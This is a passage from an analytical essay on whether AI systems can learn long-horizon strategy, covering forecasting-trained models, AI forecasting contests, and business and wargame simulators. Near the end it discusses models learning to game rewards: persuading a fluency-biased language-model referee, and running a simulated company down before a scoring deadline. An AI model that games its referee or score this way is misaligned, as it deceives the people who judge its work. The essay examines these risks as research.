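If developers can train most of the separate skills, they might not need to train on whole campaigns. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who works at METR, makes a similar argument about software in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Several people cannot usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. A month of programming is easier to divide, and teams nearly always divide a project of several years into smaller milestones. Cotra suggests that most such projects may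 be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each, much as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. In the extreme case, AI systems that could reliably do two weeks of work could make continuous progress on a project of any size, with some of them managing the others.

Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into tasks will fully work, because people benefit from a sense of the whole project that no list of tasks captures. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs that sense might itself take two months.

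Much of an eight-year campaign also consists of short tasks, such as speeches and calls to donors. Choosing the tasks is harder, because the value of one choice can depend on another. Suppose the councillor must choose a first office and a main ally, with these chances of eventually reaching national office:

| | Ally with unions | Ally with business |
|---|---|---|
| Run for mayor first | 30% | 10% |
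| Run for parliament first | 10% | 30% |

The right combination of the two choices triples the chance of success, but a developer who tested each choice separately, with the other made at random, would measure a 20% success rate for every option and conclude that neither choice mattered. The effects of real choices rarely cancel out this exactly, but separate tests will still miss any advantage that comes from the combination. Programmers have the same problem when two parts of a program work alone and fail together. They can discover the failure by running the whole program, but a councillor cannot run through a whole career as a test.

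Decomposition reduces the amount of slow learning required. If short-term systems handled everything except a dozen large decisions, the bound that Zhang and colleagues proved for learning in batches would fall to about six rounds, from 21 for a hundred decisions on the same assumptions. At eight years per round, that would still take 48 years, so a developer would also need a model that started with substantial political knowledge.

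### Strategies that no early measure rewards

In an online discussion of the essay he wrote with Edelman, Barak suggested a way to define the part of strategy that cannot be checked early. By his definition, a strategy is purely long-term if it cannot be explained by any combination of advances on the available short-term measurements that might be correlated with long-term success.

Whether a strategy counts as purely long-term depends on which measurements are on the list. If the list includes an accurate estimate of the councillor's chance of reaching office, every good move raises that estimate immediately, and no strategy is purely long-term. If the list contains only ratings, donations and endorsements, some strategies are. For example, a councillor might refuse to lead a popular stadium project because its debts will come due in six years, and do worse on all three measures until then.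 In Prentice's terms, the refusal affects the outcome by a route that the measurements don't capture.

A developer can sometimes measure early the effects that a short-term score leaves out. An accountant could examine the stadium's finances today and confirm that the debts are coming. A platform that has run one long experiment on clickbait can use the results to give quality some weight in its short-term score. Many strategies that look purely long-term may therefore become checkable once the model states its reasons, because some of those reasons are claims about the present. Strategies that rest on a hunch about how alliances will shift over several years would be the hardest to check.

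Barak also doubts that complex long-term strategies have much advantage. In his view, simple rules capture most of what is predictable about the distant future, and the rest is noise. A critic replied that wealth and technology keep accumulating over long periods, so a planner can start from a distant goal and work backwards. The same is true in politics, where allies and reputation accumulate over a career. But a developer can count allies every year, so the long-term planning the critic describes may also be fairly easy to check along the way.

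### Hard to check now, or never settled

Some strategic advice is hard to check only because its results aren't known yet. Suppose a model advising a councillor predicts in January that the party leader will resign by July and that two named allies will then support the councillor. By August, anyone can check whether this happened. Developers can store each plan with its dated predictions, ask the client later what happened, and use the answers to help train or test later models.

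Other questions remain open however long the developer waits. If the councillor wins, the developer still will not know whether a different plan would have won more easily. No result can show whether national office was worth the broken promise on housing, so training a model on that question means relying on people's opinions.

A decision about timing can only be partly checked, even after its outcome is known. The developer will eventually learn whether a councillor who broke with the leaders in the third year reached national office, but not what would have happened if the break had come in the fifth.

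## Does training on forecasts teach judgment?

A campaign relies on many predictions that prove right or wrong long before the final election. Developers can score a model on such predictions within days or weeks. Two studies from 2026 used such scores as training rewards, and both produced better forecasters. Whether this also makes a model a better strategist depends on how much of strategy is forecasting, and on whether skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones.

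### From a question to a reward

Training starts with a question that has a deadline and a clear test, such as whether the party leader will resign by 1 July. The model reads the available news and gives a probability. After the deadline somebody establishes what happened, a step called resolution, and a formula turns the probability and the result into a score. A common choice is the Brier score:

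Brier score = (probability − result)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If the model gives a leader a 70% chance of resigning and the leader resigns, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If the leader stays, it is 0.49. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. For training, the developer uses the negative of the score as the reward.

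Squaring the gap between the probability and the result rewards an honest probability. Suppose the true chance of a resignation is 70%. An answer of 70% then gets an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. If the gap weren't squared, the average penalty would be 0.42 for an answer of 70% and only 0.30 for 100%, so the model would learn to claim certainty. Statisticians call a formula proper if the true probability gets the best average score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes much more. A model that gives 99% to something that doesn't happen scores −4.6, compared with −0.69 for an answer of 50%.

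Forecasts suit the group method far better than plans do. Testing sixteen campaign plans takes sixteen councillors, but sixteen forecasts of whether one councillor will resign can all be scored against the same outcome, because a forecast normally doesn't affect it. Few groups are wasted, also because answers of 60% and 70% earn different rewards. Luck still affects the rewards, so the developer needs many questions for it to average out.

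### Training on the recent past

Developers can avoid the wait by training a model on events that have already happened but that it has not read about. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen after a chosen date, mostly days to weeks later. The model in training saw only news articles published by that date. A separate model, which could read later articles, determined the answers.

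They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions with forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025. The model made four forecasts for each question and received the logarithmic score as its reward. Training subtracted the average reward of the four forecasts from each reward but omitted the division by the standard deviation that Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence.

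The test used forecasts dated from February 2025 onwards. It included 500 questions generated in the same way and 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The table also gives the calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, Metaculus | Calibration error, generated questions |
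|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 | 22 points | 17 points |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 | 23 points | 19 points |
| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times as large | 0.211 | 0.226 | 19 points | 17 points |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.198 | 10 points | 6 points |

Training improved the Brier score on Metaculus questions by 27%, but the untrained model was hardly better than a constant answer of 50%. About 70% of Metaculus questions resolve "no", and if these 293 were typical, answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21, about the same as the larger model. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning that most events people ask about don't happen. The trained model scored 0.179, clearly better than 0.21, so it probably learned something about individual questions too.

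The results also suggest that a useful adjustment can need very little information compared with the text in pretraining. The outcomes of 5,120 yes-or-no questions contain at most 5,120 bits, and training on them halved the calibration error of a model with 32 billion parameters. That is still about a hundred times as many bits as the supermarket chain's fifty stores could supply.

The main danger in this approach is leaked answers. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article in January, then in March adds a line about a leader's resignation without changing the article's date. Training would then reward the model for spotting the added line. Turtel and colleagues excluded articles with missing or ambiguous dates, but they relied on the dates that publishers gave. The model might also remember an answer from pretraining. To prevent this, the researchers used only events after its knowledge cutoff,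 the date its training text ends, but this protection depends on that date being accurate. The untrained model's poor scores suggest that it had few leaked answers to draw on.

They also discarded questions that the second model could not resolve with high confidence. This keeps errors out of the rewards, but it also removes ambiguous questions, such as whether a party has "abandoned" a policy, which a political strategist has to deal with all the time.

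### Storing forecasts until the answer arrives

The other approach is to ask about events that have not happened yet, so no answer can leak. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gathered questions from 72 websites and kept 500 a day. At 20:00 each evening, it asked a model about events expected to resolve the next day. The model made four attempts at each question and had to search the web at least once before giving a probability. *FutureWorld* stored every attempt, including the searches. At 20:30 the following evening, it looked up the results, calculated the rewards with the Brier score, and updated the model.

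Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over time. The trained models also improved on a separate test with multiple-choice and numerical questions, and in some cases they beat GPT-5.4, a much stronger OpenAI model that had web search. Han and colleagues show the gains only in charts, so their size is hard to compare with the gains in *Future-as-Label*.

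This system limits the feedback delay to one day. About 36% of the answers were missing when it looked them up, and it discarded those questions. At that rate, only about 2,600 of the 4,000 questions in eight days would have produced a reward. Discarding late answers also removes questions about postponed votes and stalled negotiations. One question that fits the schedule well is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84 or 85°F.

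A developer could store forecasts for a year instead of a day, but by then it would have a newer model, and the stored forecasts would be out of date. It could ask the newer model the same questions, but that model's training text might include the answers. Neither problem is serious with one-day forecasts.

The models could also read betting odds on future events, because Han and colleagues did not block prediction markets. A model might therefore learn to look up what the crowd expects. That is a useful habit for a political adviser, but it doesn't help with questions no crowd has considered, such as how a particular councillor's allies will react to a private offer.

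Outcome training also seems to work on larger models. Han and colleagues describe an earlier project that trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 past questions and notably improved its forecasts. They also describe another live system that rewards the model's reasoning against a rubric, so it doesn't need to wait for outcomes.

### How good AI forecasters are

AI forecasting improved greatly between 2025 and 2026. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). About a month earlier, AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

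A more controlled comparison comes from FutureEval, in which Metaculus gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. For a question with a fixed set of answers, the score is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged about −20 points against the professionals. The professionals typically gave the correct answer about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% when the bots gave 50%. By summer 2026, the gap was 0.26 points, or 50.1% compared with 50% (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

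ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, one system ranked above the superforecasters for the first time. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The systems are also given the market price on these questions, and none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard has demonstrably beaten that price.

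Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and therefore competes with AI systems, disputes the result. It argues in *Not So Fast* that an AI system that follows market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. It also says that AI systems have not matched its forecasters in its work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small.

These contests show that AI systems can forecast well, but give little evidence of how they learned to. Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that an AI superforecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The top system on ForecastBench fits that description. Much of the progress may therefore have come from better general models and better research, with little or no training on forecasts. *Future-as-Label* is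 better evidence for the effect of training because it compares the same model before and after.

### What will happen and what would happen

A strategist has to estimate what would happen after each available action, and an ordinary forecast, such as whether a company will make a loss next year, does not provide this. Conditional forecasts seem to solve this problem. A developer can ask the model whether each company will make a loss next year if it replaces its chief executive, then score the model after the year ends on the companies that did.

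Companies tend to replace their chief executive when results are already poor. Suppose half of all companies are in trouble, and the forecaster cannot tell which. A new chief executive lowers the chance of a loss from 70% to 60% in a troubled company and from 20% to 10% in a healthy one. Half of all companies replace their chief executive, and 80% of those are in trouble. Then 50% of the companies that replace their chief executive will make a loss, compared with 30% of the others.

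A model gets the best possible Brier score by forecasting a 50% chance of a loss if a company replaces its chief executive and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A board that relied on those forecasts would keep a chief executive it ought to replace, because 35% of companies would make a loss if they all made the change and 45% would if none did. A model that answered 35% and 45% would score worse by 0.0225 on average, because each figure is 15 percentage points away from the frequency the developer observes. Training on conditional forecasts would therefore teach this model to give worse advice.

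Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes the same problem in elections. The Democrats might win in 2026 because the economy is already bad, in which case a victory would predict a bad economy in 2027 without causing it. Researchers suggested to Alexander that forecasters could make a separate forecast for each combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI system. In the chief executive example, one circumstance would be enough, because separate forecasts for troubled and healthy companies would show that replacement helps both. But this is the same adjustment that failed on Facebook's advertising records, and it works only if the list includes every important circumstance. At least one company already tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well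 it works.

About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought that AI systems still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement. The institute is now using the game Freeciv to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reset the game and compare a model's forecast with the actual effect of a single decision.

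Outside games, randomised trials offer forecasting questions without this problem. If a party plans to send two fundraising letters to randomly chosen members, a model can predict which will raise more money, and the result will show the effect of the letter. The gene experiments that Bereket and Leskovec used also showed what followed an intervention. A developer could train a model on thousands of trial results from marketing, medicine and public policy. The model might learn a lot about how people respond to prices and messages, but much less about decisions that nobody randomises, such as when to break with a party's leadership.

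Forecasting practice also doesn't involve searching for options. A model that correctly gives two proposed alliances a 20% and a 30% chance of success will choose the better one, but it may never think of a third with a 60% chance. In training, the questions are already written, and writing good ones can take a lot of work. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees, a method for generating questions that help people think about long-term uncertainties. In a case study on AI risk, its researchers interviewed 24 people to find such questions.

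Neither training study tested whether the models that forecast better also made better choices. A simple test would be to give the models past randomised trials they had not read about, ask them to choose the better option in each, and compare their choices before and after training.

### Does skill matter less further ahead?

Nearly all of these forecasts cover a day to a few months. Barak and Edelman argue that skill helps less the further ahead one forecasts. Their example is the weather, where a sophisticated model is far better than a simple rule at predicting the next few days, but its advantage shrinks over longer periods until it does no better than the seasonal average. They expect much the same in economics and politics. They also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions that are neither trivial nor hopeless.

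Chaos, the tendency of small errors to grow rapidly, would explain this pattern. If errors double at a steady rate, the time over which a forecast remains useful is:

useful range = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days and a forecaster can tolerate an error 100 times the initial one. The forecast is then useful for about 13 days. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the initial measurements adds less than 7 days. Errors in forecasts of party politics may not have anything like a fixed doubling time, but if they do, even an enormous advantage in information would make forecasts useful only modestly further ahead.

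Barak and Edelman offer some evidence from people's careers. On the Swedish army's entrance tests, men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information well were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that the tests may stop being useful at that level because able people have strengths in different fields. The scores also show whom companies and voters choose, which is weak evidence about what a much more capable planner could achieve.

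Kosoy's main objection is that the argument from chaos in the weather applies only to systems that, like temperature, stay within limits and return to the same long-run pattern wherever they start. Wealth and technology don't behave this way. If one strategy makes a company grow by 5% a year and another by 7%, the second is only 2% ahead after a year but 46% ahead after twenty. In this case, being able to identify the better strategy becomes more valuable with time.

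Barak replied that simple rules capture most of what is predictable, including such trends, because complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. He referred to theorems about functions of many yes-or-no inputs. Suppose, for example, that a plan depends on 101 facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and each with a 5% chance of changing before the plan produces results. A rule that follows the majority of the facts will still give the same recommendation about 86% of the time, while a rule that depends on whether the number of true facts is odd or even will do so only half the time.

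Kosoy doubted that Barak's claim would hold unless it were stated more rigorously. The example shows that some complicated plans are fragile, but not that the best long-term plan is simple. Choosing a 7% growth rate over a 5% one is easy once someone knows both figures, but estimating them for two untried strategies may take great skill.

A planner can also benefit from skill without seeing far ahead. Suppose two councillors start with equal support, and one makes better choices that let their support grow by 1% a month more than the other's. After eight years, that councillor will have 2.6 times as much support as the rival. The councillor needs only good short-term judgment and the ability to change course. Barak and Edelman could accept this, since they expect people to have short-term AI systems that provide the same monthly advantage. Their argument is therefore stronger against elaborate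 plans fixed years in advance than against strategies that adapt.

### Forecasts over several years

There is very little direct evidence about how accurate AI systems are over several years, and the systems that matched professionals in 2026 are too new to provide any. A system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after its developer submits it. A good record on short-term questions offers only limited reassurance about long-term ones, because even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions, as *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues.

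When change is rapid, forecasts can be wrong even a few months ahead. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. He considers this an underestimate. One such forecast is weak evidence of poor judgment, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts don't think there is anything unusual to explain.

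Long-range forecasts are difficult to test on past events because current models were trained on text about those events. Withholding news from a model does not remove what it learned in pretraining. If a developer asks a model with a 2025 knowledge cutoff to predict the next ten years as if it were 2015, the model may recall what happened instead of forecasting it.

A developer could train a new model only on text written before 2015 and immediately score its ten-year forecasts on thousands of questions. The model would probably be weaker because it would have less to learn from. Many of the outcomes would also depend on the same events, so a model that happened to predict a pandemic around 2020 would score well on hundreds of questions about travel, trade and employment because of one good guess.

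## What do simulated companies and conflicts teach?

A developer who tests long-range forecasts on past events has only one version of the past to use. A simulator, a program that calculates how an imagined company or country responds to each decision, can supply as many versions as the budget allows. The developer can restart it to try a different decision, and waits for a computation instead of years of real events. In one test from November 2026, AI models ran a wholesale business for 859 simulated quarters, or about 215 years. But what a model learns this way is useful only if real customers, rivals and voters respond roughly as the simulated ones do.

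### Running a company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts models in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the model's score is the cash the company holds after 500 days. The model sets prices, advertising and research budgets, buys server capacity and negotiates with large customers. Costs are immediate, while the benefits of research or a better reputation can take weeks to appear. The model can't observe how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records and simulated social media posts.

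Sixteen models played three times each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished its best run with $12.6 million, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. No other model ended a run above $1 million. Each of these three also went bankrupt in at least one run, and Sol in two. A simple program that used fixed prices and a few rules, with no language model, ended with $15.8 million.

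The comparison gives the program an advantage, because Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying different combinations in the simulator and keeping the best, whereas the models had no practice runs. The program's lead is therefore partly evidence for trial and error, since a crude search with resets found a better strategy than any model did without them. Chen and colleagues estimate very roughly that a perfect player could earn at most $2.2 billion, well above what the program or any of the models earned.

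The game was hard for reasons besides its long horizon. When Chen and colleagues shortened it to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished above its starting cash. They conclude that models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a near goal, though 50 days also leaves little time for investments to pay off. Removing the competitor made the full game much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model they tested without one.

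The scoring rule also gives no credit for revenue after day 500, a flaw that would matter in training. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of the game and Sol had none by day 420. That may have been good play under this rule, but a model trained on the score could learn to run companies down by a fixed date, which few owners would want.

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a different benchmark that is also called CEO-Bench. In each of its 13 scenarios, a model moves money between a company's divisions, and a program marks the plan against written rules instead of simulating the company's profits. Its scores are not comparable with those above.

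### Rivals that adapt

NovaMind's competitor is a formula that raises customers' expectations over time, and raises them further when the company improves its product. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) instead had eight firms, each run by a different model, compete for the same customers for 500 days. In other runs, a rule-based program replaced one of the models. Across 27 markets, GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average and GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000. Qwen 3.8 Max gained $8,000, though it lost money on average in a repeat of some of the markets. The program lost $47,000, and the other five models lost between $115,000 and $435,000.

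Yan and colleagues had also chosen their program by searching in a simulator, but that search involved no language models. The program then competed against seven of them. This may be one reason it did worse than the program in Chen and colleagues' test, which played the game it had been tuned on.

Yan and colleagues could rerun a market with one firm under different management and measure the effect on that firm and its rivals, which no historian can do. With Astra in charge instead of the program, the firm earned $116,000 more and its seven rivals together earned $350,000 more. With Sol in charge, the firm earned $132,000 more but its rivals earned $221,000 less. Account records suggest that Sol took more customers from its rivals, while Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in sales.

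Even so, most effects of one particular model on another were too unstable to measure. Only four of the 56 pairs showed an average effect larger than its typical variation across five runs. Because rivals responded differently from one rerun to the next, a developer training a model to handle a specific rival would need to replay each market many times.

### Noticing a delayed effect and acting on it

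*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes SMB Bench, a simulator built to study slow feedback. A model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler every morning for 90 days. The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. In some versions of the business, a restaurant that receives less than it ordered will order less in later weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, its orders fall by two-thirds. The model can prevent this by switching on protection, which buys any missing goods from a local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. In other versions, short deliveries have no effect on later orders, and the model cannot tell from what it sees on the first day which version it is in.

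Sixteen models completed 859 quarters. Only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, and none of them beat it reliably. A longer program based on wholesalers' own practices earned $10,800 a quarter, more than any model.

| | Chen and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated business | Software company, 500 days | Eight rival firms, 500 days | Wholesaler's buying desk, 90 days |
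| Models tested | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Simple program | $15.8 million in final cash | Lost $47,000 | Gained $6,400 |
| Best model | $12.6 million, best of three runs | Gained $117,000 on average | Gained $7,700 on average |
| Models ahead of the program | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Bansal and colleagues read the notes that nine of the models kept. Short deliveries reduced later orders in 323 quarters. The models wrote down that connection in 69 of those quarters (21.4%), and in only 12 (3.7%) they also protected all six customers within three mornings of the note. xAI's Grok 4.7 recorded the connection in 26 quarters and never acted on it in time. On day 33 of one quarter, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 blamed the falling orders on outside demand. It switched on protection on day 71.

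The 3.7% figure somewhat understates how well the models did. By day 14, Astra was already protecting about 94% of these customers' orders, and Gemini 4 Argon nearly all of them, so they often had little left to notice or correct. But none of the nine models reliably added more protection after day 14 when orders were falling than when they were not.

In one run, a model created its own evidence by protecting only some customers at first. Gemini 4 Argon protected two of the six customers on day 2. By day 10 those two were ordering as much as before, while orders from the other four had fallen by nearly half, and it protected the remaining four that morning. Grok 4.7 instead left protection off until it saw proof of harm. This did no damage in the version where short deliveries had no later effect. In the version where they did, its unprotected customers cut their orders by at least 80%, and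 it still listed the effect as unverified in its final notes.

The models also often failed to act on their own forecasts. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down how much of a product it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Two of the models wrote 50 notes calling for more stock after shortages, but raised their orders in only 8 of those cases. When Bansal and colleagues replayed the episodes with the extra orders placed, the result for the quarter improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. Training that improves a model's forecasts may therefore do little to improve its decisions unless it also rewards acting on those forecasts.

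### Training from replayed mornings

Bansal and colleagues then used the simulator for training, starting with one small skill, deciding how many onions to order after the shelves had run empty. They scored each morning's order separately. Training reliably raised this score, but profit for the whole quarter fell, and the improvement did not carry over to other stores.

The onion score was a poor proxy because it left out the rest of the business. Onions share a lorry with other products, and a supplier charges a dispatch fee if the combined order is too small. Stock left over from one morning keeps ageing, and money spent on onions cannot buy anything else. Early prototypes ordered so much that the warehouse turned away up to 306 cases in a quarter.

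Training a model to imitate successful runs did no better. Bansal and colleagues trained an open model on 65,235 recorded actions from the 44 most profitable runs, and it became much better at predicting those actions. But when it took over the business on day 60, it broke down before the end of the quarter in 17 of 24 attempts, mostly because it wrote malformed commands. It never beat the run it had taken over. A plausible explanation is that the records included the leading models' actions but not the private reasoning behind them.

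The more promising method used resets. Bansal and colleagues took a quarter that a leading model had already played, chose a morning between day 60 and day 85, and replayed the simulator to that point. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, then finished the quarter four times. Each attempt started with the same stock, debts and customers, and faced the same random events. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the quarter's profit was higher than the leading model's, and 0 otherwise.

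In one case, the original player lost $3,632. Two attempts, with orders of 1,364 and 956 kilograms of produce over the first three mornings, lost $907 and $748 less. The other two, with orders of about 650 kilograms each, lost about $100 more than the original player. One of these had protection switched off, and the other ran out of cash.

In this design, identical starting points remove confounding, and identical later events remove most of the luck from the comparison. Starting late shortens the horizon to between 5 and 30 mornings. The score is still the profit for the full quarter, so a model can't gain by doing better on onions at the expense of everything else. The final accounts also subtract the value of customers the model has driven away, which discourages it from running the business down before the last day.

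Using dollars as the reward worked less well than the simple 1 or 0. The simulator recorded a breakdown as a loss of about $65,000. Suppose three attempts each lose $20,000 and the fourth breaks down. Training compares each surviving attempt with the average of the other three, a loss of $35,000, so it treats the $20,000 loss as $15,000 better than expected and reinforces it. From the same starting mornings, the share of attempts that reached the end of the quarter fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% with the simple reward.

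Bansal and colleagues tested the model before and after training on a business that it had not seen, with the same instructions both times.

| Twelve test quarters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 (25%) | 1 (8%) |
| Times the model switched protection off, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| How often its reasoning recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

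The clearest change was that the model stopped abandoning customers it had decided to protect. It recognised the underlying problem about as often as before, so training seems to have made its actions more consistent without making it better at diagnosing the problem.

The financial benefit is uncertain. The average gain was $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133 (a t-value of about 1.3). If the true gain is this large, each version would need about 28 test quarters, instead of 12, for the expected t-value to reach 2. The fall in severe losses is also weak evidence on its own. If training had no effect and the quarters were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance that at most one of the four severe losses fell in the trained group. On the business that Bansal and colleagues used for development, the untrained model did better under the selection rule they had set in advance.

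Advice that people wrote after studying simulated records improved results much more than reinforcement learning did. On the development business, the untrained model lost an average of $8,599 a quarter with basic instructions. It gained $1,216 once the researchers added advice on estimating demand, limits on the length of calculations, and two rules drawn from other simulated businesses, including one to protect every customer from the first day. Part of this improvement came from fewer breakdowns. Training raised the average gain only to $2,419.

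Protecting customers consistently also created a new problem, because the trained model had not learned to buy goods early enough to keep its promises affordably. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for Astra, and about 90% of the model's spending on these purchases came when it could have ordered the goods from a wholesaler on credit. In normal quarters, when customers did not punish short deliveries, it lost $3,557 while Astra gained $5,218.

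These results don't show a limit on what simulators can teach, because the training used only 64 attempts, and half of the groups of four gave no signal. DeepSeek-R1 learned mathematics from about 5.3 million attempts. Running that many long simulations would be expensive. Fable 5's best run of NovaMind cost $265 in usage fees, so 5.3 million such runs would cost about $1.4 billion at that price, though a developer training its own model would pay less.

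### Who decides whether a plan worked?

A wholesaler's profit follows from its orders and prices, so a simulator can calculate it. It is much harder to write a formula for whether a threat deters an enemy or a speech calms a crowd. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) defines wargames as simulations of conflicts in which the participants' decisions influence future events. In many wargames, a referee decides what each move achieves.

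Military officers have argued for two centuries about how much freedom that referee should have. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reports that the earliest games in the 1820s used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many referees relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up refereeing, according to the college's publication War Room (2026).

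Epstein measured how consistently language models referee, using 378 moves from nine games about an AI security incident. For each move, the player stated the odds of success with arguments for and against, the referee set a target, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and had the same model referee every move twice. Between 3% and 6% of the results changed on the second run when the model could only adjust a target from the rulebook, compared with 14% to 16% when it set the target freely.

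These changes can be invisible in the totals, even though training depends on the individual results. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the number of successful moves differed by only 8.

A biased referee is more dangerous than an inconsistent one, which mainly adds noise that more games can average out. Suppose a model proposes a blockade that would work 30% of the time and supports it with a fluent argument. In another attempt, it proposes a negotiation that would work 50% of the time and describes it in two dull sentences. A referee swayed by fluency gives the blockade a 60% chance and the negotiation 45%. A die roll then decides each outcome at the referee's odds, so training favours the blockade, and more games would reinforce the mistake. The model would learn to persuade the referee, a skill that rewards can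 improve, as the experiments on political persuasion found.

Epstein measured only how often rulings changed, not whether they were right or whether eloquence influenced them. Chen and colleagues give an example of this last risk from an earlier business simulator, Vending-Bench, in which a language model played the supplier and could reward unrealistic promises. To avoid this in NovaMind, they used explicit rules for almost every outcome. Epstein cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that a referee is the dominant player because whoever decides the outcomes of moves controls the reality that everyone else sees. A fixed rulebook has the same power, but a model can't change the outcomes through persuasion.

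### Rewards that make players passive

Even with a rulebook, the developer has to choose the reward. In *MiniHedgemony*, Wang and Soatto simplified a wargame from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which two sides divide limited military resources over 20 turns. They trained small programs by self-play, starting with 150 million turns (about 7.5 million games) against rule-based opponents.

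When the reward was the game's own score, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. The attacking side improved 1.8 times as fast as the defending side for the same amount of practice. Wang and Soatto think defence is harder to learn because it depends more on working out what the opponent is planning.

Wang and Soatto then tried to make the programs more prudent. One version of the reward added a heavier penalty for bad outcomes, and another penalized taking action. Both made play worse. The programs explored less, more games ran out of time, and sometimes both sides just protected their scores. They attribute this to the game already rewarding caution, which the extra terms then counted twice. Ng and colleagues proved that an extra term is safe if it rewards only changes in how promising the situation is, but neither of these terms was of that kind.

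A developer training a model to advise on political crises could easily make the same mistake. Caution is sensible in such a model, but a simulated crisis may already punish recklessness, and an additional penalty could produce an adviser that lets every deadline pass. According to War on the Rocks, a national security website, many wargames played by people err in the other direction, giving players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action.

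### Threats that nobody asked about

Open-ended strategy games test whether a model detects a slow change before it becomes decisive. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a developer who builds AI for governments describes connecting models to Civilization VI, a commercial game with six ways to win. In one game, the model had the strongest trade network and good relations with its neighbours, but for about a hundred turns it missed French culture spreading through every city. When it finally detected the spread, it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear weapons, but France still won by a means other than culture.

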